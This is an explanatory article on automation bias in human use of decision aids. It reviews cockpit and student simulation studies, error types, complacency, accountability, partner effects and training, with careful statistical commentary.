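# Automation bias in decision support: errors of omission and commission

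## What is automation bias, and when does relying on an aid count as an error?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for information oneself. A decision aid alerts a person to events, recommends an action, or does both, but the person still makes the decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, spell-checkers, car navigation systems and software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Psychologists studying airline pilots introduced the term in the 1990s, after the industry had automated much of the cockpit in the hope of reducing human error. People rely on these aids in large part because they are right most of the time.

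Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago gave the standard definition of automation bias in 1996. They defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". An automated cue is whatever the aid presents, such as a light, a message or a suggested heading, and the absence of a light also counts. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer for little effort. In automation bias, the shortcut replaces the work of looking at the gauges, the road signs or the patient's chart and weighing what they show. A pilot who reads an alert, compares it with the engine instruments and then acts has used the aid as one source among several, which is not automation bias even if the decision turns out badly.

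Later definitions varied slightly. In a 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues equated the bias with the errors that come from the shortcut, whereas Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, called it "a flawed decision process". The difference affects how researchers can measure the bias. They can count wrong answers if the bias is the error, but if it is the process, wrong answers are only a symptom, and counting them misses the process whenever the aid happens to be right.

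### Two functions, two errors

An omission error occurs when a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it, even though other evidence showed it. For example, a driver heading for the airport might miss the exit because the navigation system gave no instruction, even though the airport sign was in plain view.

A person makes a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a navigation system directs a driver the wrong way down a one-way street, and the driver turns in despite a no-entry sign on the corner and parked cars that all face the other way.

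*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, includes warnings as well as directives in its definition of commission errors, so a false alarm can also produce one. Pairing alerts with omissions and recommendations with commissions is therefore a rule of thumb. People also use alerting tools as a source of advice. Designers of mammography software intend its marks only as prompts to look, but a radiologist may take the lack of a mark as a reason to dismiss a suspicious area.

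A second pair of terms describes the behaviour behind the errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, take the terms from the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting because the aid has given a warning. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means taking no action because the aid has given none. Both are intended uses of an aid, but they become errors when the aid is wrong. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors. The same person can show little compliance and still show strong reliance. For example, a household whose smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast soon stops responding to it, but may still sleep soundly because the alarm is quiet.

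### The engine-fire simulation

Research on automation bias grew out of a flight simulator study at NASA Ames, done before the effect had a name. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two computer checklists with a paper one. Twelve airline crews, four per checklist, flew a short-haul trip of four legs. One electronic version required a pilot to acknowledge each item by hand. The other sensed which items the crew had completed and marked them automatically.

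Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, staged an emergency on the last leg, just after take-off from San Francisco, and examined what the crews decided. A fire warning flashed for nine seconds and went out, with no high temperatures or other sign of fire. Both engines lost performance, but the right one lost far more, producing very little thrust and low instrument readings. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of crews with an electronic checklist followed its advice to shut down the wrong engine, even though cockpit indicators contradicted it. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same error.

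Those percentages come from only four crews per condition, so 25% is one crew and 75% is three. Across both electronic versions, five of eight crews shut down the wrong engine. Chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 25% and 75%. If four crews out of eight were going to err whichever checklist they used, a random split into two groups of four would put at least three of them in the electronic group about 24% of the time. All twelve crews landed safely, and an experienced pilot who observed from the cockpit gave the crews with the most automatic checklist the highest marks for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, against 3.8 and 3.9 for the other two groups). The study is useful for forming a hypothesis but not for estimating the size of an effect.

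The crews' conversations are more informative than the percentages. Crews that left both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages information gathering when it encourages crews to read the system's state from the checklist instead of the system itself. They concluded the same about crews who performed the steps from memory. This slightly weakens the idea that automation is essential to the error, since a well-practiced routine can apparently also keep crews from checking the system.

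### Complacency is something else

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires. It describes how a person spreads attention over time, so an operator who checks too rarely is complacent even when the system works and no error results. Automation bias concerns a particular decision in which a person used the aid's output in place of other information. The two often occur together, because people who seldom check will mostly decide on the aid's output alone. But a pilot can also check the gauges, see that they contradict an alert, and follow the alert anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and they call the failure to check weak automation bias.

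Alberdi and colleagues complain that researchers do not agree on what complacency is or how to measure it. In their own work on computer-aided mammography, they found effects that complacency could not explain and that could occur even when users openly mistrusted the tool. False prompts are one possible cause. A tool tuned to miss fewer cancers usually marks more harmless spots as well. Radiologists want to account for each mark, which takes time and attention, and they may then fail to finish their own search of the image. A radiologist can therefore miss a cancer without having relied on the tool, so omissions made while using an aid are not always caused by trust in it.

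### Evidence within reach

An error counts as automation bias only if the person had information available showing that the aid was wrong. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Laboratory studies can make sure that participants have this information. Skitka, for example, told student participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, and displayed the aid and the gauges on one screen.

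Outside the laboratory, "available" is harder to define. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise the role requires, making their best mental effort, could recognise that it contradicts the aid. Information in the system does not qualify if the design or the workload makes it unreasonably hard to get at.

Two military cases illustrate this distinction. During the Iraq War in 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect, which gave them reason to doubt it. In Gaza, Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to produce lists of potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals. Jovchevski and colleagues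 argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, the killings that followed from errors were not automation bias and are better described as wrongful or malicious use of the system.

Researchers list workload among the factors that affect how often automation bias occurs, yet under the proposed definition, a missed gauge no longer counts as automation bias if workload is high enough. The definition does not say how heavy the workload must be before a missed gauge stops being evidence of a shortcut.

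Whether reliance on an aid counts as automation bias also depends on the motive. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but still preferred to use it, because it reduced their personal and professional risk. Deferring to the output for self-protection may be a worse habit than automation bias, but it is a different one, and reminding people to check the output against other information would not fix it.

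### Moray's objection

Even when the evidence is within reach, not looking at it may be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to the literature on complacency. An operator usually has several things to watch, and watching a system that hardly ever fails takes attention from systems that fail more often. The best policy is to check the reliable system only occasionally, even though the operator will then miss some faults. If a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds and the best use of the operator's time is to glance at it once a minute, the operator will catch about one fault in six, and missing the other five is not evidence of complacency or bias.

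Alberdi and colleagues report that Moray also disliked the word itself, because it implies that the operator is at fault when the problem often lies in the tool. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon made the related point that operators who know an aid is imperfect may still choose to depend on it under heavy workload, to save their attention for other tasks.

The following example uses invented costs to show how much depends on the stakes. Suppose the aid is wrong on 6% of events, matching the 6 in 100 that the aid missed in Skitka's experiment, and a check always catches the fault. Let *c* be the cost of one check and *L* the cost of a fault that gets through.

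- Checking every event costs *c* per event.
- Never checking costs 0.06 × *L* per event on average.

Checking every event is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 0.06 × *L*, which means *L* must be more than about 17 times *c*. If a check takes three seconds, a fault that takes less than 50 seconds to fix is not worth looking for. If the aid is wrong once in a thousand events, *L* must be more than 1,000 times *c*. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time but checks catch only half the faults, *L* must be more than about 33 times *c*.

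People act on the failure rate they believe an aid has, which can be wrong. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid gave notice of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. By their estimate, checking was worthwhile if missing a fault was at least about five times as bad as having to check, so they had more reason to check than if they had known the true rate.

Weighing the effort of checking against the harm an error could do does little to justify the crews' reliance on the aid in the engine-fire simulation. Checking the engine instruments takes seconds, and shutting down the better engine after take-off could crash the aircraft. The same comparison gives someone good reason to rely on a spell-checker for an office memo.

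Whether Moray's objection defeats the charge of bias depends partly on what a bias is. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts. On the functional account, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence leaves them open, which is not wrong in itself. On the norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. Moray's objection has force against claims of bias in the second sense, because anyone who alleges a departure has to say what the standard was.

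Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey responded to that challenge in a 2010 review. They argued that researchers can observe how people check advice and compare it with a norm, rather than infer poor checking from a missed fault. An investigator can list beforehand the readings that would confirm or refute a piece of advice, then record which of them the person opens, as some experiments went on to do. Someone who accepts the advice after opening two of the five necessary readings has not fully verified it, whether or not the advice was right.

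This answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open whether the norm should be full verification or the best use of limited time. The two standards differ when faults do less harm than the 17-to-1 ratio requires, because verifying everything then wastes effort. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* adopts the second standard. It assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Under that cost function, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation did have higher monitoring costs. Their monitoring also became more efficient over time, which does not fit the earlier conclusion that complacency explained their poor performance.

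## How often did pilots and students make these errors, and why?

The 1992 engine-fire simulation involved too few crews to show how often pilots make these errors. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) ran another simulator study with airline pilots trained on "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. When the automation did not report something, the pilots made omission errors 55% of the time. When it gave a false engine-fire warning, every pilot shut the engine down.

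Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and that the fire warning appeared as a message on the crew-alerting screen. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the right procedure, but the magazine reports that "virtually all" of them, rather than all, shut the engine down. Kate Goddard's thesis on automation bias cites a 1997 report of the work as showing no commission errors, which conflicts with both accounts.

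When the pilots explained their decision, 67% also described at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues concluded that pilots tend to "remember" the cues they would expect to see. A pilot's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether the pilot checked anything, so later researchers had to find ways to record the checks directly.

The pilot study also did not measure how many of the same events people miss without the aid. Some omissions would happen anyway, so we can conclude little about the aid from the 55% omission rate alone.

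### The student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames made that comparison with 80 undergraduates and published it in 1999. The students used W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), a simplified NASA flight simulation on a computer screen divided into four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. In another, a square moved across a map, and the student pressed a button each time it passed a marker. The third part showed the gauges. If one gauge went into the red, the student pressed its button, and if three did at once, the student pressed a reset button. The last part displayed messages from the decision aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them.

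Half the students had the aid and half did not. The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid gave no advice on six, wrong advice on six and correct advice on the other 88. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the six events with wrong advice are calculated from the other averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
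|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. This is the best evidence that the aid causes omission errors, because both groups faced identical events and had the gauges in plain view. On the six events where the aid's advice was wrong, aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never followed it, and 23% followed it all six times.

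Skitka reports that the aided students were 65% accurate on events where the aid was silent, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% seems to be a mix-up with the commission error rate, since 3.92 errors out of six is 65%. Aviation Today reports the rates correctly, with 41% errors when the aid was silent and 65% when it was wrong.

Overall the aid still helped. It gained the students about 11.2 correct responses on ordinary events and cost them about 6.2 on the twelve failures, a net gain of five. Whether an aid like this is worth having depends on how often it fails. Per event, the gain was about 0.127 when the aid worked and the loss about 0.516 when it failed. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the two cancel out when

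0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.20. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events, and at 20% the benefit would have gone.

This calculation assumes that all mistakes do equal harm and that people would make errors at the same rates with a worse aid, but neither is likely. If a mistake on a failure event did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the aid did more harm than good even at a 12% failure rate. But people who see an aid fail one time in five would probably watch the gauges more closely. The comparison also slightly favors the students without an aid, because they could not make commission errors and seem to have got all six of those events right. If they had done only as well on them as on ordinary events, the break-even point would rise to about 23%.

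### Effort, trust and shared responsibility

Skitka and Mosier's main explanation was that people put as little mental effort into a decision as they can, and an aid lets them get an answer with almost no effort. The student experiment gives this only mixed support. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as students without it, and reported trying just as hard. They also did no better at the joystick task, so if the aid saved them any attention, they did not use it there. They may have saved effort without noticing, which a questionnaire would not detect.

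Another explanation comes from research on groups. People clap and cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone, and they may similarly make less effort with a computer if they treat it as a teammate. Among the students who had the aid, those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But the students answered these questions after the last flight, and someone who had followed the aid for an hour might well say it had taken over the job, whatever their reason for following it.

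In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey favoured overtrust as the explanation, meaning that people trust a system more than its performance warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though the researchers had told them it made twice as many errors as they themselves did.

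This explanation does not fit the W/PANES students well. They underrated the aid's instructions, as they did its alerts, guessing that about 82% of the instructions were right when 94% were. All of them also remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who compared the aid with a gauge would therefore have had no reason to choose the aid, yet the students followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate did tend to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. But that belief was correct on average, and a person can hold it without thinking the aid more reliable than the gauges.

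The data on perceived reliability are hard to use because Skitka's table and text contradict each other. In the table, students made fewer errors the more often they thought the aid gave bad instructions, as one would expect. In the text, the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

Trust in a computer may matter more when its advice is easy to check. In earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, where all the information was easy to get, a belief that computers make better decisions than people strongly predicted whether participants followed a computer's advice when it was contradicted. In a later paper, they found only a weak link between that belief and commission errors. They thought that attention and effort matter more than beliefs about the computer when information takes work to find.

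### Three written scenarios

A person could make a commission error by never looking at the other evidence, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. The remedies would differ, since a more prominent gauge helps mainly when the person has not been looking at it.

Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to look at the gauges. Students read a short description of an emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and answered questions to confirm they had understood it. They then made a series of choices between the computer and the gauges. Before each choice, they read how reliable the computer was (50%, 80% or 90%), how reliable the gauges were, and how much danger they were in. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1, so a student with no preference would average zero.

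Seventy students decided which of two aircraft engines to shut down, 69 decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, none of which suggests a preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and students split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

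An average of zero can result when people lean in opposite directions. In the aircraft study, the most common individual averages were about +0.33 and −0.33, so many students picked the same source about two-thirds of the time. The personality tests explained little about who leaned which way. In each study, a different scale correlated weakly with a preference for the computer.

Students did prefer acting to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, they favoured a shutdown in about 68% of choices when only the computer indicated one was needed, and in about 69% when only the gauges did. The preference was strongest when failing to act could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood, even when only the less reliable source indicated they should, but not in a dangerous one.

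A tendency to favor action could account for some commission errors. The aids in the earlier experiments always told people to act, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing, so a pilot who shut down a healthy engine may have been erring on the side of action, not deferring to the computer. But this tendency cannot explain all the errors, because some students chose the wrong action over the right one. When three W/PANES gauges went into the red together, students knew to press the reset button, but some pressed a different one because the aid told them to.

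Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they do not look at the other information available. The scenarios are evidence against a general prejudice in favour of computers. But students answering them at a desk had just read both sources and their exact reliabilities, and had no joystick to hold steady, unlike students in the simulator. The scenarios cannot show where the W/PANES students were looking when they followed bad advice.

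### What operators checked before they erred

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin recorded which readings operators checked, using a simulation called AutoCAMS. The operator supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which runs automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An automated aid then diagnoses the fault. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on them, then appear for ten seconds each. The researchers listed in advance the readings needed to check each diagnosis and logged every click.

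In two 2008 studies, Elin Bahner, Manzey and colleagues found that between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally not checked its diagnoses properly, and few participants who opened all the necessary readings made the error. Both results fitted Skitka's conclusion.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students and assigned 42 of them to work with an aid. They warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who erred, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid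 was wrong.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not match the diagnosis, but those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in, and compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The timing alone does not prove this, because a student who notices a mismatch will slow down to think about it. But the timing does make it less likely that these students noticed the contradiction and deliberately discounted it, since weighing it up should also take time.

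A second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
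- One had opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four in the middle group said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. Like the airline pilots, they reported evidence that fitted the diagnosis but had never been on the screen. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had opened. A questionnaire cannot fully separate a failure to take in a number from a false memory formed moments later, and the middle group was very small. Still, the results mean that a record of someone opening the right gauge does not prove that they checked it.

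These figures probably understate how often people fail to check. The students had hours of training and clear orders to verify, and in the first experiment they opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings. But they checked less thoroughly when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones, which required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. This supports the effort explanation better than the W/PANES questionnaires do, because it is based on what people did.

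The second experiment also suggests that growing trust was not the main cause of commission errors. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and their trust in it dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as it got later diagnoses right. They did not check less as their trust returned. They opened about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were also not clearly more likely to err than those who had seen five.

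### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias, the failure to check, as negligence. They regard strong automation bias, in which the person sees the contrary evidence but follows the aid anyway, as deference, which means treating the aid's judgment as more credible than one's own because it comes from the aid.

Six of the eleven AutoCAMS errors at least roughly fit the weak form, and one fits the strong form. The other four fit neither. Those students tried to verify the diagnosis, so they were not negligent in the same way, but they had not noticed the contradiction and so could hardly have overruled it.

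It is also unclear whether the strong form is a bias. Someone who doubts their own judgment and has seen an aid do well may be right to defer to it. Aviation Today raises a similar possibility about pilots, who may assume that they have fallen behind events rather than that the computer is wrong. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the aid is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the aid is right in about 69% of disagreements. A person who always defers will abandon a correct answer in the other 31%. An experimenter who counts only those cases will see bias, even though always deferring is the best policy here.

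Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether someone trusts an aid too much depends on how good the aid is, not on how confident the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it has usually been right. But the officer also knows that the system's training data included too few people with irregular incomes, and this applicant has an irregular income. The officer's low confidence does not excuse deferring, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

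The example shows that deference can be biased even when the person is unsure. It does not show that deference is biased when the person has no such reason, and in many experiments there is no way to tell. One is a pathology experiment that the philosophers use as their main example of strong bias. Specialists changed correct estimates after seeing an AI system's, but the researchers did not control for how confident the specialists were.

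They also cite a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. People will therefore act against their own assessment because of an AI label, but whether they gave the label too much weight depends on how accurate such advice is.

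The case for bias is much stronger when the contrary evidence is an instrument reading rather than a person's own estimate. The W/PANES students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed, the aid had to be wrong. A student who noticed the disagreement had no good reason to follow the aid.

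## Do accountability, a second person or training reduce the errors?

If people follow bad advice mainly because they haven't checked the other evidence, getting them to check it should reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues tried making people accountable for their performance, giving them a partner, and teaching them beforehand about errors of omission and commission. Some kinds of accountability and one kind of training reduced students' errors, but a partner made no measurable difference. The results for professional pilots are less encouraging.

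### Accountability

Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's performance to someone else. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes why researchers thought it might reduce these errors. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify a judgment gave less weight to what they learned first and thought about the question in more complex ways. An alert is often the first thing a person learns about a problem, so accountability might lead them to check the gauges as well.

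Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people in a simulated cockpit were less prone to the bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. All or nearly all the pilots shut down the engine after the false fire warning, so the difference must have been mainly in omissions.

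This second comparison does not show that feeling accountable prevents errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots who flew carefully may also be more willing to report feeling accountable than pilots who missed several events. And the researchers looked for this pattern after the assigned conditions had shown no effect. They could have grouped the pilots in many ways, and one grouping could have matched the errors by chance.

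Accountability may still reduce errors, even though the assigned conditions had no effect. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. If that explains the result, students should respond more strongly, because they have no such obligations in a laboratory.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on 181 students. They held four groups accountable for different things: overall performance, accurate responses, fast responses, or tracking the target well with the joystick. A fifth group was not accountable for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer errors of omission and commission. Students accountable for speed or tracking did not improve.

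The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to account for. Another possible explanation is that the students were responding to a goal rather than to the prospect of justifying themselves. Those who were told they would have to account for their accuracy also learned that accuracy mattered, and they might have tried just as hard if the experimenters had simply asked for it. The results for speed and tracking fit this explanation, because checking a gauge takes time and attention away from both. The result for the group accountable for overall performance fits it less well, because "do well overall" is hardly a specific goal. A group with an accuracy goal but nobody to answer to would have helped to separate the two explanations. The distinction may not matter much to employers, but accountability is unlikely to make staff check if they are judged on how many cases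 they clear.

Wilkins found only one other published experiment on accountability with automation, though that count leaves out the 1998 pilot study. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountability may have made them depend less on the poor aid, but with only about 13 students in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

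In both experiments, the researcher was present as an authority figure, which few workplaces can manage all day. Wilkins therefore tested accountability without an authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The cause of the differences is unclear, because believing that nobody is collecting data is itself a reason not to try. The game also gave players no advice to verify, so it is weak evidence about automation bias. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

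Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems to do less. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants (93, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*) chose between job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Those whose instructions stressed their responsibility for the decision checked the system's output no more than a control group did. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, which is being ready to explain oneself to someone. This may explain the result, because a person can accept the obligation without expecting to have to explain the decision.

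### A second person

Two people should catch more than one. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the arithmetic. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two equally good inspectors working independently will between them find

1 − 0.3² = 91%.

The calculation depends on the word "independently". Two pilots watching the same screen are not independent if the aid's silence reassures both of them.

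Having a partner can also lead each person to put in more or less effort. People often do better on familiar tasks when others are present, an effect called social facilitation. Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make. Skitka assumed that this response would be watching the instruments, in which case a partner should help. But if a person is most inclined to follow the aid, Zajonc's theory predicts that a partner will make errors more likely.

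The opposite effect is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. In a 1989 study by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

Skitka tested the effect of a partner on automation bias with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four flights in W/PANES, the flight simulation from the earlier student experiment. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving as many of 75 two-digit multiplication problems as possible. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

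Having a partner made no significant difference to either type of error. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If two students each had a 31% chance of missing an unreported event (1.85 out of 6) and watched independently, both would miss it only about 10% of the time. Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events, compared with about 1.85 for students working alone. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. It could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half an error, so it rules out the full benefit expected from two independent observers but not a modest one.

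The set-up also gave co-pilots a reason to neglect the monitoring, because an experimenter could count the multiplication problems they solved but had no comparable record of how carefully they watched the gauges.

Professional crews train to check each other's work, so they might gain more from a partner than students do. Mosier and colleagues studied such crews at NASA Ames and published the results in 2001. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in these crews, but that the study had no control group of pilots flying alone. Cymek writes that two aviation studies, apparently this one and the student experiment, compared teams with individuals and found no advantage for teams. Skitka and Cymek could both be right if Mosier's team compared the crews with the single pilots from 1998. Skitka's description is more specific and comes from a direct collaborator of Mosier's team. If it is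 correct, the study shows that professional crews make these errors, but not how many more they would make alone. Kate Goddard and colleagues excluded studies of groups from their 2012 systematic review, so it provides no evidence on this question.

Later work on loafing helps to explain why a partner may add so little. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor and cross-check an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who believed that only the team's performance would count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the combined results of two partners were no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams found more failures.

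Loafing of this size can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a person working alone finds 80% of failures. Two such people working independently would together find 96%. If being paired makes each person find 25% fewer, each finds 60% and together they find 84%, only four percentage points more than one person working alone. The gain is smaller still if both tend to miss the same failures.

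In the 2018 experiments, whether adding a second person was worthwhile depended on individual feedback, which is a form of accountability.

Partners who work one after the other do not always loaf. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets, with no decision aid. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first's marks. Neither partner showed signs of loafing, and pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the other, the second inspectors could see the marks. They searched for much less time than the first inspectors and found about as many targets with fewer false alarms. The pairs again found more targets than individuals.

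People seem to treat a colleague's marks much as they treat the output of a decision aid. Cymek describes earlier experiments on chemical quality control in which the second inspector saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner. These inspectors checked much less but put no extra effort into their other task, just as the aided students in W/PANES did no better with the joystick. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. This suggests that people reduce their effort partly in response to how good the earlier check was, and Moray made the same point about reliable machines.

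*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people loaf when working with a robot by comparing people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who received boards a robot had already inspected. Cymek's 2024 paper cites recent research as suggesting that people may loaf with robot partners too.

### Training and prompts

The experiment with pairs of students also tested training. One group was told, as in earlier experiments, that they could check the aid's instructions. A second group was told that they must check them. A third group received the same order, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

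| Training | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", plus teaching about the errors | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with normal training. These students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after learning that people tend to follow them.

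Skitka reports that this training also worked significantly better than the order to verify, but the published figures give that claim little support. With about 32 crews in each group, chance alone would typically make the gap between two groups vary by 0.4 to 0.5 errors. The gap between the third group and normal training, 1.25 errors, is three times that size, but the gap between the third group and the second, 0.72 errors, is only one and a half times. The order to verify may therefore account for some of the reduction in errors.

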